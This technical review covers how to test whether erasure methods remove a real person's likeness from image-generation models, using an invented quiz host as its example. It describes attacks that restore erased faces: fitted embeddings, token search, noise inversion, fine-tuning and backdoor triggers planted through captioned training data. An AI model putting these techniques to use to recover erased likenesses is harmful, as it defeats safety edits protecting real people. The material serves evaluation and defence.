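UCE cut recognition on long descriptions from 7.5% to 0.3%, the best sign in this benchmark that editing a name can also affect descriptions of the person, though stray first names in the prompts may explain part of the drop. Concept ablation more than doubled recognition on short descriptions. It also made other celebrities more recognisable than they were in the unedited model (89.6% against 78.7%), so the extra training may have made its faces clearer. Forget-Me-Not, a fifth method, reduces the model's attention to the name. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it raised recognition on short descriptions from 7.1% to 14.3% but made other celebrities less recognisable, so clearer faces don't explain the increase.

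### Why one person can come back completely

Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, tried to use only indirect prompts that worked on the original model. GPT-4o wrote a hint of 20 to 40 words, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew it, and a smaller model checked whether the target had appeared. If it hadn't, GPT-4o tried again, up to five times. For three of the four celebrities they tested, the researchers took descriptions from Yang and colleagues instead. They then erased each target with eleven methods and scored the results with

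$$M_2 = \lambda \cos\left(E(f(p)),\, E(f_C(p))\right)$$

Here *p* is the prompt, *f* is the original model, *f_C* is the erased model, and *E* turns an image into an embedding. If a captioning model and a question-answering model both detect the target in the erased model's image, λ is 0. Otherwise λ is 1, and the score is the similarity between the original model's image and the erased model's image.

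Celebrity erasure was mostly robust to rephrasing. The eleven methods' average scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.75 for celebrities, compared with 0.18 to 0.58 for art styles. The exception was Donald Trump, for whom descriptions produced scores of 0.00 with ESD, 0.02 with concept ablation and 0.01 with SalUn, which retrains only the weights most relevant to a concept. A score of zero implies that both checkers found him in every image. Yet all three scored 0.97 on a related measure when the prompt used his name. The other eight methods scored between 0.58 and 0.76 on descriptions of him.

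ESD's celebrity average of 0.55 therefore combines a complete failure for one person with scores between 0.64 and 0.83 for the other three. The averages in *EMMA* may obscure similar cases. One person out of 50 who reappeared every time would raise the average by two percentage points, and ESD's figure for long descriptions is 2.1%. That figure could mean that one person always reappears or that everyone reappears occasionally. These are very different results for the people concerned, so testers should publish a figure for each person.

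Both studies found that most erased celebrities don't reappear, but only one found a total failure. The choice of prompts is probably the main reason for the difference. Fuchi and Takagi searched for prompts that worked, while *EMMA* used untested prompts written by ChatGPT. Yang and colleagues' descriptions had usually produced matching faces on Stable Diffusion XL, but those in *EMMA* rarely did on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The models and face-matching rules also differed, so the wording can't explain the whole gap.

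The results also depend on which people are tested. Trump is not among the 50 celebrities in *EMMA*. He is one of the most famous people alive, and Yang and colleagues found that more famous people were more likely to appear in response to descriptions. His hair and his usual suit and tie may also have made him more likely to appear, but a sample of four people is too small to separate these causes.

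The scoring could bias the results in either direction. The face detector in *EMMA* uses only the face, while Fuchi and Takagi's two checkers were given the whole picture and could have counted hair or dress as signs of the target. But both checkers had to find the target, and commercial AI models often decline to name real people. Any such refusal would have counted as a successful erasure.

Their score is also a poor guide to evocation. Suppose the original model draws Aldecott on his stage, and the erased model draws a stranger on the same stage in the same suit. If the checkers don't recognise Aldecott, the score will be close to 1 because the pictures are alike. A viewer who knows the show may well name Aldecott in both.

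### Aliases and combinations

The only alias test here is in *SHIFT*, and it concerns a cartoon character, Snoopy. *SHIFT* tests two aliases besides "the Peanuts dog". The CLIP score for a match with "Snoopy" fell from 24.6 to 17.0 for "Charlie Brown's dog" and from 22.4 to 14.2 for "Schulz's beagle character". Both ended about as low as the score for the name itself.

All three aliases contain a proper name closely tied to Snoopy. Their equivalent for Aldecott is "the host of *The Ninth Bell*", and the result may not carry over to a prompt that only describes a suit and a bell. The strength of the steering depends on how similar the embedding of the whole prompt is to that of the erased name. On prompts about five other subjects, the steering switched off in 47% of cases. A description with no words linked to Aldecott's name might switch it off as well. In a separate test on nudity, steering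 cut detections by 90% on prompts that mentioned nudity and by 73% on prompts that didn't, which is a milder version of the same effect.

Snoopy is also easier to test than a person because he has one standard design. Aldecott has aged over twenty years on television, and photographs show him from many angles.

A much larger test of combined cues covered only objects, not people. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) introduced SEE, a benchmark built from 79 everyday objects. Each prompt could specify one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, or omit any of them, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object. The researchers tested six erasure methods and generated four images per prompt.

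After an erasure, the object still appeared in 23% to 34% of images made from prompts that should no longer have produced it, compared with 93% before. A model that no longer drew "a bird" might still draw "a red bird". Erasure worked less well the more a prompt differed from the erased wording. Erasing a person's name may therefore fail to block prompts that describe the person, since a description can be very different from the name.

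Saha and colleagues also erased whole categories, such as "vehicle", and then asked for members of them, such as "car". In seven of the eleven categories, every method still produced the erased kind of object in more than 80% of images. The closest equivalent for people would be to erase "quiz host" and then ask for Aldecott by name, whereas the usual problem is that a description can still produce a person whose name was erased.

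They also found that when a prompt asked for an erased object with some attribute next to a second object, the attribute often moved to the second one. After "bench" was erased, a request for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. Such transfers rose from about 35% of images to between 52% and 61%. If this also happened with people, an edit that removed Aldecott might put his mustard suit on the scorekeeper, and the image could still evoke Aldecott for viewers.

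### When the description does all the work

The main difficulty with name-free prompts is that a detailed enough description can make any good model generate a figure like Aldecott. The table above therefore includes a control model that was never trained on images of him.

Both models should get the same prompts and settings, and the same viewers should judge both sets of images without knowing which model made each image. Only the difference between the two models' results is evidence about the erasure. No published erasure test appears to have included this control for a person.

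The best control model would be the same model retrained without pictures of Aldecott, but retraining is usually too expensive. A cheaper choice is a model whose training data ends before he became famous, or one that can't draw him for some other reason. The tester should confirm that it can't draw him by prompting it with the title of his show as well as his name, because a model might have learned only one of them.

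The control also has to be about as good at following descriptions as the erased model. A tester can check this by prompting both models for an invented host in a green suit with a silver whistle and counting how often each draws everything requested. If the control leaves things out more often, the gap between the models will be too wide, and the erasure will seem less effective than it is.

Longer descriptions can make this comparison less informative. If a prompt described every feature of Aldecott's face, viewers might identify him in 80 images out of 100 from either model, and the difference would be close to zero whatever the erased model had kept. Short prompts leave more for the model to fill in, so the tester can look for details that nobody requested. If a prompt mentions only the suit and the stage, and the erased model adds a brass handbell in 25 images while the control does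 so in one, the erased model still links the bell to the rest of the scene. Aldecott's face is even better evidence, because none of the eight prompts describes it and the control should almost never produce it. The face-recognition network found it in 15 of the erased model's images from the full description.

If viewers identify Aldecott in images from both models, the user's description was enough to bring him to mind. That helps the developer show that the erasure worked, but it doesn't make either picture safe to publish. Vanna White's common-law claim over Samsung's robot survived, although the robot did not come from a model trained on photographs of her. An advertiser could face the same kind of claim for publishing a picture from either model. The prompt might strengthen that claim, since someone who asks for the suit, the bell and the stage together probably has Aldecott in mind.

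Whether the narrower laws on portraits and digital replicas apply depends on the figure itself, so which model drew it should not matter under those laws either.

Erasing Aldecott more thoroughly would not prevent the kind of identification that the control model produces. A developer would instead have to stop the model from drawing that combination of suit, bell and stage for anyone, or add an output filter.

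## Testing with optimised prompts and with access to the weights

An optimised prompt is a text string or embedding that an algorithm finds by searching for inputs that restore the erased concept. The search usually needs a copy of the model. Other tests train the model further or change how it generates images. The table orders the tests by the access they need.

| Test | Access it needs | Who could do it |
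|---|---|---|
| Type in text that an algorithm found on another model | A prompt box | Users of a hosted service, and anyone with the weights |
| Submit a picture, an embedding or starting noise prepared elsewhere | A service that accepts such inputs | Users of some hosted services, and anyone with the weights |
| Search for text, embeddings or starting noise on the erased model itself | A copy of the weights | Anyone with the weights |
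| Change the model's internal signals while it draws | The weights and the program that runs them | Anyone with the weights |
| Train the erased model further | The weights, or a service that offers training | Anyone with the weights, users of some hosted services, and the developer by accident |
| Plant a trigger before the erasure | Influence over the training data or the original model | An outsider who acts before the developer does |

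A hosted service runs the model on a company's own computers and sends users only the pictures. If the developer offers the model without Aldecott only in this way, users can't search its weights or alter them. They can still type in a string that somebody else found using a public model of the same family.

### Fitting an embedding to photographs

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) introduced Concept Inversion, the best-known test of this kind. The attacker can use but not change the erased model's weights, and has some pictures of the target from an image search. Allowing changes to the weights would make the test trivial, since further training on enough pictures would restore almost any erased concept.

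Concept Inversion adds an invented word to the model's vocabulary. It then looks for the embedding *v* that makes the erased model as good as possible at removing noise from the attacker's pictures:

$$v^{*} = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert n - \Phi'(z_t, c_v)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here *z_t* is a noisy version of one of the pictures, *n* is the noise, and *c_v* is a prompt that contains the invented word. The original training minimised the same error by adjusting the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only *v* changes. The attacker can then use the invented word like any other, for example after "a photo of". An edit that acted on the name "Perrin Aldecott" may have little effect on the invented word.

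In 2023 Pham and colleagues found that this attack worked on all seven erasure methods they tested, which to their knowledge were all the methods published for Stable Diffusion by that September. Across ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 0.2% of the ESD models' images when the prompt used the object's name and in 60.1% when it used the fitted embedding. For UCE the figures were 2.9% and 59.4%. With the fitted embedding, the ESD figures ranged from 6.2% for cassette players, which the classifier recognised in only 6.4% of the original model's images, to 94.2% for parachutes. Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods work rather like an input filter, and that the concept is still in the model under a different embedding.

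That result is now history in one sense, because developers have since built methods to withstand this attack, and some do.

### Searching for text that anyone can type

A fitted embedding usually matches no real word, so a user with only a prompt box can't enter it. Token search finds strings that the user can enter. The best-known version is UnlearnDiff, an attack that minimises the same error as Concept Inversion but accepts only tokens from the model's vocabulary.

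The supplement to *SuMa*, a paper on a newer erasure method, explains the procedure. The program keeps a table *X* with one row for each position in the prompt and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The entries in a row add up to 1 and show how strongly the search currently favours each token. The program picks the highest entry in each row and records the choices in a table *Y* of ones and zeros. It then looks up the embeddings of the chosen tokens:

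$$c = YZ$$

where *Z* lists the embedding of every token. It measures the error with this prompt, adjusts *X* to reduce the error, and repeats.

Optimising a prompt is harder for the attacker than Concept Inversion, because far fewer inputs are allowed. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens, whereas an embedding can lie anywhere in a space of 768 dimensions. The optimised strings tend to look like nonsense, but they are text, so an attacker can publish them.

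Some searches work without photographs. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack P4D, which searches for a prompt that makes the erased model's noise predictions match those of the original model. Ring-A-Bell calculates a direction from the difference between prompts that contain the concept and prompts that don't, then builds new prompts from that direction. Ring-A-Bell doesn't need the erased model to do this, so it is the attack most relevant to a hosted service.

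### Results for real people

*SuMa* reports both attacks on models from which the researchers had erased David Beckham, Elon Musk or Adam Lambert. The table gives the average success rate across the three people on Stable Diffusion 1.4, calculated from the published figures. The prompts in the first column contain the person's name.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Token search | Fitted embedding |
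|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 87 | 86 | 91 |
| Concept ablation | 4 | 79 | 86 |
| MACE | 1 | 65 | 88 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2 | 52 | 76 |
| STEREO | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| *SuMa* | 2 | 18 | 12 |

These methods perform almost equally well on ordinary prompts, but MACE does hardly better than no erasure against a fitted embedding. AdvUnlearn's training includes attacks, yet token search still succeeds against it half the time, and embeddings succeed more often.

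STEREO, which also searches for attacks before it erases, resists both, but it makes the model's images worse. Its average score on FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, is 26.3, compared with 17.0 for the original model and 17.9 for *SuMa*.

The *SuMa* method trains with two losses. For the first, it fits several embeddings to the target, one after another, and treats them as directions that span a small region of the embedding space. This loss makes the model respond to that region as it would to a reference region, which represents something else of the same general kind. The second loss comes from concept ablation and acts on the target's name.

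Neither loss alone is enough to erase a person. Attacks on Musk succeeded at a rate of 0.73 with the first loss alone, 0.77 with concept ablation alone and 0.09 with both losses. The 0.09 is not very precise, since another table in the same supplement gives 0.18 for Musk on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.07 on version 1.5. Adding the second loss to the first lowered the rate from 0.69 to 0.12 for Beckham and from 0.57 to 0.05 for Lambert. The six objects and characters in the comparison were easier to erase, and the first loss alone kept the rate below 0.5 for all of them.

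The researchers suspect that fitting an embedding combines what the model still retains about closely related concepts to reconstruct the person. If so, a developer who wants to erase Aldecott has to address his name and the other ways of generating his face at the same time.

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a different set of methods in *TEA*. They erased ten celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran token search on 50 images of them. It succeeded on 92% of the images for ESD, 76% for UCE and 38% for GLoCE, which adds a small switchable module for each person. It succeeded on only 6% for AdvUnlearn, 6% for DES and 4% for the researchers' own method, TEA, all of which edit the text encoder. The difference between 6% and 4% is one image. Ring-A-Bell was weaker against every method, succeeding on 16% of 250 images for ESD, 8.4% for UCE and 0.8% for TEA. The researchers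 did not try fitted embeddings.

AdvUnlearn's 6% here is hard to reconcile with the 52% in the table above, since both figures come from the same kind of token search. The two groups erased different people, and one erased ten at once. They may also have used different versions of AdvUnlearn and different criteria for a successful attack, for instance on images that show no face. Until somebody runs both set-ups side by side, a developer should not quote either number as AdvUnlearn's resistance to token search.

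TEA edits only the text encoder and leaves the network that draws the picture unchanged. This creates another weakness, which no attack on the input can reveal. Farashah and colleagues moved encoders edited for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX, where they reduced nudity without further training. Someone with the weights should likewise be able to undo the erasure by putting the original encoder, which is public, back into the erased model. Users of a hosted service can't do this, so TEA's low figures are much more meaningful there.

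### Inputs other than text

Editing tools often start from an existing picture. One technique, inversion, runs the generation process backwards to find the starting noise from which the model would reproduce that picture. The tool can then generate the picture again with a different prompt. An erasure that acts on words may not affect the information already in the noise.

Weng and colleagues compared text, fitted embeddings and inverted noise as inputs to models erased with three methods, including Receler, whose training also includes attacks. They also compared attackers who prepare the input using the erased model with those who have only the original. The erased concepts were ten kinds of vehicle and animal, not people. The table shows the percentage of images in which a detector found the erased object.

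| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with the object's name | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Text from Ring-A-Bell | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding fitted on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding fitted on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Noise from the original model, no text | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Noise from the erased model, no text | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

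Keeping the weights private makes attacks that use embeddings much less effective. The success rate against ESD falls from 91.1% to 41.2% when the attacker has to fit the embedding on the original model instead of the erased one. But the researchers raised the rate to 74.0%, still without access to the erased model, simply by adding slight random changes to the pictures before fitting.

Keeping the weights private protects much less against inverted noise, and for UCE it makes no difference. A hosted service that lets users edit uploaded pictures should therefore run this test even if nobody outside the company has the weights. Weng and colleagues also propose a defence for the operator, which locates the region where the erased object is forming partway through generating an image and overwrites it with fresh noise. On noise from the erased model, this cut the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for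 ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE.

### Recovering the face or supplying it

Concept Inversion has a problem as a test of erasure, because the face it produces might come from the attacker's photographs and not from anything the model still holds. The photographs show Aldecott's face, and the program adjusts the embedding until the model can draw pictures like them.

How much information an input can supply depends partly on its size. Five tokens can hold about 78 bits, enough for a short description but not for a photograph. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an embedding for one word has 768 numbers. The starting noise has 16,384, as many as the latent that the decoder turns into the finished picture, so it can hold the whole picture.

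In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues nevertheless use starting noise to argue that models retain erased concepts. They inverted pictures of six erased concepts, none of them a person, on models from nine erasure methods, and the models redrew the pictures closely from the resulting noise. To test whether a model might draw such noise at random, they measured its distance from ordinary random noise and divided this by the same distance for noise from unrelated photographs. A ratio near 1 means that a picture of the erased concept is about as likely as any other photograph. Their illustration of thorough erasure has a ratio of 43, but the highest they found for the nine methods was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes.

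These measurements show that the erased models can still generate the pictures, but whether that counts as memory depends on the definition. Rusanovsky and colleagues define memory as the ability to generate an image or concept, whether that ability comes from training pictures or from general skill. By this definition, a model trained without any pictures of Aldecott would "remember" him if it could reproduce his photograph. It probably could, because good inversion methods reproduce ordinary photographs with very small errors.

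The researchers concede that inversion may look too powerful for this purpose. To address this, they cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result. The model reproduced the shuffled picture badly, and the noise was less likely than for the intact church, so inversion doesn't work equally well on every image. But no photograph looks like shuffled squares, and the relevant comparison is with an intact photograph of somebody the model doesn't know.

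Pham and colleagues ran a suitable control for embeddings. They fitted embeddings to concepts that were well represented in Stable Diffusion's training data and to others that were probably absent from it. They also trained two models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second model's training data. In both experiments, the fitting worked much worse for concepts the model had not learned. So an embedding can't easily supply something wholly new. A new face may be easier, since the model has already learned thousands of faces and only has to combine their features.

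Other results are mixed. After STEREO had erased Beckham, an embedding fitted to pictures of him never made the model generate him again, so photographs aren't always enough. But in Pham and colleagues' study of art styles, the 50 raters found images from fitted embeddings closer to the artists' real work than images the unedited model had made from the artists' names. The pictures must have added something that the names did not, even if only a more exact way to specify the style.

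*SuMa* reports that embeddings fitted to a model edited with the first loss alone brought a person back on that model but failed on the original one, whereas embeddings for objects and styles worked on both. The result for people seems to rule out the simplest version of the objection, in which the embedding is a description of a face that any similar model could draw. It doesn't prove recovery, since a search that runs on one model may find an input that exploits that model's peculiarities.

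A tester can settle the question for Aldecott by fitting embeddings to people the model never learned to depict. In this invented example, twenty men of about his age agree to supply the same number and kind of photographs. For each man, the tester fits an embedding on the erased model and generates 100 images. Viewers who have never heard of any of the men match each image to one of five portraits.

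They match 71 of Aldecott's images correctly. For the other men, whom the model had never learned, the average is 38 and the highest figure is 55. Guessing would give 20, so the photographs supplied part of each likeness. But Aldecott's figure is 33 above the other men's average. If he were no different from them, he would have only a 1 in 21 chance of having the highest figure.

The tester then repeats the procedure on the original model, where Aldecott scores 83 and the other men average 40. The erasure therefore reduced his advantage over them from 43 to 33, or by only about a quarter.

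The tester can also crop the photographs to the face and paint the background grey, so that they contain no suit, bell or stage. If the erased model then draws the man in a mustard suit, the suit came from the model. This is the best use of a fitted embedding for the evocation criterion, because it shows whether the model still associates his face with the things that usually surround him.

### Interfering while the model draws

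Lu and colleagues, whose results for fitted embeddings on objects and art styles came up earlier, also tested the same models in ways that need no search for an input. Their simplest probe adds extra random noise after every step:

$$z_{t-1} = (\text{ordinary result of the step}) + \eta\,\epsilon$$

Here *ε* is fresh noise and *η* sets its strength. An edit may only have steered the generation process away from the concept, and the extra noise may let the process return to it. The probe raised the share of images showing the erased concept from 1.0% with ordinary prompts to 27.7% for the version of ESD that leaves cross-attention unchanged, from 4.4% to 21.9% for UCE, and from 0.0% to 1.1% for STEREO.

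Random noise contains no picture of the target, so this probe avoids the problem of supplying the target itself. However, the researchers ran it several times for each prompt and kept the image that CLIP rated closest to the concept, so some of the increase may come from having more tries. A fair comparison would also keep the best of the same number of ordinary images.

In another probe, the original model runs the first few steps and the erased model finishes the picture. When the original model ran five of the fifty steps, the erased concept appeared in 42.7% of the UCE model's finished images. When it ran ten, the share was 62.1%. For STEREO, the share rose from 3.2% to 21.2%. The original model supplies a blurred outline, which for Aldecott might already include the posture and the yellow of the suit.

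The third probe is inpainting, in which the model fills a hole in an existing picture. Lu and colleagues had a classifier judge the whole picture, including the part around the hole, so the high recognition rates (62% to 69%, against 78% for the original model) are weak evidence about the erasure. The probe could be very informative when the erased concept is a person. The tester takes a photograph of Aldecott on his stage, blanks out the head and has the erased model complete the picture, which still shows the suit and the bell. If the model produces his face more often than a control model never trained on pictures of him, it still links those surroundings to his face. Some hosted services offer inpainting as an editing tool, so this test is also relevant to models whose weights have not been released.

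The published version, in Lu and colleagues' NeurIPS paper, adds guidance from a classifier, a separate program that recognises the concept and steers the image towards it. This probe therefore again brings in information about the concept from outside the image model.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervene deeper in the network. They use a sparse autoencoder, which represents a model's internal signals as a combination of a few features from a large set. They run the original model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as "cat" and "dog", and record which features respond to the difference. They then find the features whose response weakened most after the erasure. While the erased model generates an image, they add the original model's values for those features to its signals.

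The audit covers six erasure methods and thirteen concepts, none of them real people. Counting the better of two settings, the erased concept came back in 40 of 67 combinations of concept and method. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, but art styles, fictional characters and logos returned in only 14 of 39. The researchers call these results exploratory because test results had already influenced some of their choices.

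Detectors made those judgments, and they sometimes classify a patch of fur as a cat. Three people therefore rated 80 images from one test, in which UCE had erased cats. They recognised a cat in 12 of 20 images made with the added signals, compared with 2 of 20 made with random signals of matched strength, 18 of 20 from the original model and 1 of 20 from the erased model on its own. This is good evidence about cats under one erasure method, but it does not show that the same holds for faces.

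It is also unclear whether the signals recovered the concept of a cat from the erased model or supplied it. In an earlier trial, Shi and colleagues added the cat signals while the model generated images from 40 prompts for dogs. The detector found cats in 29 of the images, compared with 2 when they added nothing. The signals come from the original model and can evidently put a cat into an image prompted for a dog. The researchers leave open how much the erased model had retained.

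Some failed attempts to restore an erased concept would still matter if the concept were a person. One attempt to restore Spider-Man produced a gloved hand in his web-shooting pose on a grey suit, but the detector's score was too low for it to count as a success. Viewers might well have named him from the hand, which would be a leak under the evocation criterion.

### Training the erased model again

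Anyone with the weights can also continue training the model. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) did this without trying to restore the erased celebrities. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of seven methods, trained the resulting models on pictures of other, randomly chosen celebrities, and then prompted them with the erased names.

The face detector recognised the erased celebrities in 14.4% of images after ESD, and in 95.0% after the extra training. The figure for MACE rose from 4.2% to 39.1%, and for EraseDiff, another method that retrains the model, from 0.0% to 69.3%. For UCE it rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%.

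The new training pictures showed none of the erased people, so they can't have supplied the faces. This is therefore the clearest evidence here that ESD leaves people's faces in the model. Training on other celebrities probably repairs a general link between names and faces that the erasure had disturbed. Suriyakumar and colleagues also analysed a simplified, linear diffusion model and found that an erased concept will inevitably return to some extent if the new training moves the weights even partly along directions that the erasure had suppressed.

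UCE withstood the extra training almost perfectly, but token search defeated it on 76% of images in Farashah and colleagues' test of ten celebrities. A developer who had run only one of the two tests would have badly misjudged how safe the model was.

This risk also applies to hosted services. If the developer erases Aldecott in March and trains the model on new photographs in June to improve its portraits, the model may again produce his likeness for every user, even without an attack. The developer should repeat the whole test after each update, including the simple prompts with his name.

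In their object tests, Suriyakumar and colleagues also saw erased objects appear in response to prompts for something else. For example, a prompt for an aeroplane produced a car. In Aldecott's case, a user might ask for another quiz host and get Aldecott. A tester can check for this by generating images of other presenters after each update.

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used two procedures to retrain models edited with UCE and ESD, and found that erased concepts often returned after a small amount of training. One procedure, DreamBooth, trains the model on a few pictures of the target and ties them to a new word. When the target is a person, this has the same problem as Concept Inversion, but worse, because the attacker also changes the weights. DreamBooth was designed to teach models things they had never seen, so its success is very weak evidence of what an erasure left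 behind.

Their other procedure turns ESD's formula around. It trains the model towards this target:

$$\text{target} = \Phi(z_t, c_{\text{anchor}}) + \gamma\left[\Phi(z_t, c_{\text{name}}) - \Phi(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

Here γ is a positive number, and the anchor for a church could be "building". This equation adds the difference that the name makes, whereas ESD subtracts it. If the erased model makes the predictions on the right-hand side, the training can only amplify whatever effect the name still has, so recovering the person would be good evidence of a remnant, but if the original model makes them, the training copies the person back.

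### Triggers planted before the erasure

In the backdoors that Braun and colleagues studied, the attacker trains the model, before anyone erases the target's name, to treat a trigger word as it treats that name:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \Phi(z_t, c_{\text{name}}) - \Phi'(z_t, c_{\text{trigger}})\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here Φ is the clean model and Φ′ is the one the attacker is altering.

The attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the weights by publishing pictures of the target with captions that contain the trigger, then waiting for a developer to collect them as training data. Braun and colleagues report that this got past celebrity erasure in up to 80.2% of images. In other versions of the attack, the attacker alters the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or the whole drawing network, and uploads the result for others to use. Three of the six erasure methods in the study,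 including AdvUnlearn and Receler, search for remaining ways to generate the target, and backdoors still got past them.

A planted trigger is also dangerous on a hosted service, because the attacker only has to type it. The trigger can be a random string, so a tester is unlikely to find it by testing the finished model. A developer can reduce the risk by starting from weights of known origin and by searching the training data for pictures of Aldecott with nonsensical captions.

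## Judging whether an image identifies the person

Most erasure studies use software to decide which of the images produced by the prompts and attacks identify the target person. The software may be a classifier that picks a name from a fixed list, a face-recognition network that measures how similar two faces are, or a vision-language model. A few studies use human judges. These methods use different amounts of the picture, so they can give different results for the same image.

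| Judge | Realistic replica | Recognisable likeness | Evocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity classifier | Finds the face if the name is on its list, but not whether the image looks like a photograph | Misses hair, build and posture, and may miss drawings | Cannot detect it |
| Face-embedding similarity | Finds the face of anyone with a reference photograph, but not whether the image looks like a photograph | Misses hair, build and posture, and may miss drawings | Cannot detect it |
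| Vision-language model | Can assess both the face and the realism, but may take the name from the surroundings | Can assess the whole figure if the tester hides everything else | Can detect it, but may link a scene to a person when viewers would not |
| Panel of people | Can assess both | Can assess the whole figure if the tester hides everything else | Can detect it if the viewers know the person's public work |

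### A classifier with a fixed list of names

Most papers on erasing people from image models use a face classifier built by GIPHY, a search engine for animated images. When GIPHY (2019) released the classifier, it reported 98% accuracy on the faces of more than 2,300 of the most popular celebrities on its site. According to VentureBeat's *Giphy's Celebrity Detector can find GIFs of over 2300 famous faces*, one network finds the faces in each frame, and another turns each face into a list of numbers and produces possible names. A last step groups similar faces across frames and assigns one name to each group.

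The detector would report perfect erasure for Perrin Aldecott, or any real person not on the list, even if nothing had been erased.

For people on the list, the detector is reasonably good at recognising faces. Das, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?*, accepted it as a good measure of whether a celebrity's likeness had been removed. It can also show that erasure has failed. In their tests of models that edit a user's picture, its accuracy never fell below 86% after erasure with existing methods such as MACE and UCE.

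Counting only the detector's top choice discards its confidence in each name. *REVISION* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also recorded that confidence when testing a method that edits finished images. Before editing, the detector's confidence in the right name was 0.87 for Brad Pitt and 1.00 for Elon Musk. Afterwards it was zero for both, and the best-matching wrong names scored at most 0.26 for any of the four people tested. With an older editing method, confidence in Donald Trump's name averaged 0.22 after editing, while the best match averaged 0.37. A top-choice count could record many of those images as no longer identifying him, even though the detector's scores still showed some resemblance.

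The most serious problem is that the detector can't identify anyone until it has found a face, so an image without a detectable face counts as a successful erasure, whatever else it shows. Suppose that an erased model generates 100 images from Aldecott's name and the detector, retrained to include him, identifies him in three. If only 40 of the images contain a detectable face, the leakage rate is 3% of all the images but 7.5% of those with a face. The other 60 might show empty landscapes, which identify nobody and suggest over-erasure, or a man in a mustard suit from behind, whom viewers could recognize at once.

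Lu and colleagues, who developed MACE, report the share of images with faces next to the recognition figures, and every test that uses this detector should do the same. A tester should also look at the images without faces, because the share alone doesn't show which of them are landscapes and which show the man in the suit.

Dropping the images without faces is no better. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper and colleagues excluded a name if any of its four images failed face detection. This rule excluded few names because fewer than 2% of images of real people failed. If half of a model's images failed after erasure, and the failures were independent, the same rule would exclude about 94% of the names.

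### Measuring how similar two faces are

A face-recognition network can compare any two faces, so it doesn't need a list of names. The software scales each face's embedding to length 1, then multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two embeddings and adds the products to get the cosine similarity. This similarity tends to be near 0 for unrelated faces.

To turn this score into a yes or no, the tester sets a threshold using pairs of photographs of different people. One photograph each of 500 people gives 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. The tester calculates the similarity of every pair. If the tester accepts false matches for 1% of pairs, the threshold is the value that the highest 1% exceed. This threshold is less precise than one based on 124,750 independent pairs, because all the pairs come from the same 500 photographs.

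A threshold only holds for the network and image preparation used to set it. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) found that researchers had ignored this when testing methods that subtly alter photographs to stop face-recognition systems from matching them. Of the thirteen methods they examined in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, ten used the same four thresholds, one per network. They traced these values to a 2021 paper, but none of the papers explains where the values came from.

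Real face-recognition systems find the eyes, nose and mouth, rotate and scale the face to a standard position, and crop it. Most of the thirteen methods instead gave the network the whole photograph or a rough box around the face. Parlayıcı and colleagues calculated the correct thresholds for a 1% false-match rate on 500 photographs, and measured how many false matches the borrowed thresholds allowed.

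| Network | Borrowed threshold | Correct for aligned faces | Correct for whole images | False matches with borrowed threshold, aligned faces | False matches with borrowed threshold, whole images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

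A similarity of 0.30 is a clear match for IR152 but clearly not for FaceNet, so a reported similarity means little unless the paper names the network. The correct thresholds are higher for whole images because photographs of different people share backgrounds and framing, which makes their embeddings more alike. This matters for Aldecott because two strangers on the same blue stage might score higher than they would in the street.

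In an erasure test, a threshold that is too low makes the erasure look less effective than it is. With MobileFace on whole images, a model that retained nothing of Aldecott could still appear to draw him in about one image in twenty. A low threshold also makes the original model look able to draw him when it wasn't. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that low thresholds had inflated the success rates of two methods meant to make one person's photograph match another person. In their own runs, the correct thresholds lowered those rates from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%.

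Even a threshold calculated on the right network may be too low for a particular person. Random pairs include young women matched with old men, who are easy to tell apart, whereas an erased model prompted for Aldecott will often generate silver-haired men of about his age. Scoring a few hundred generated portraits of such men against Aldecott's photograph would give a better set of comparisons.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of 500 such portraits score above 0.34 but 6% score above a borrowed threshold of 0.24. Suppose also that 15 of the erased model's 100 images from the full description exceed 0.34 and 22 exceed 0.24. The seven extra matches at the lower threshold could easily be strangers, since about six images would be expected to exceed 0.24 even if none of the 100 showed Aldecott.

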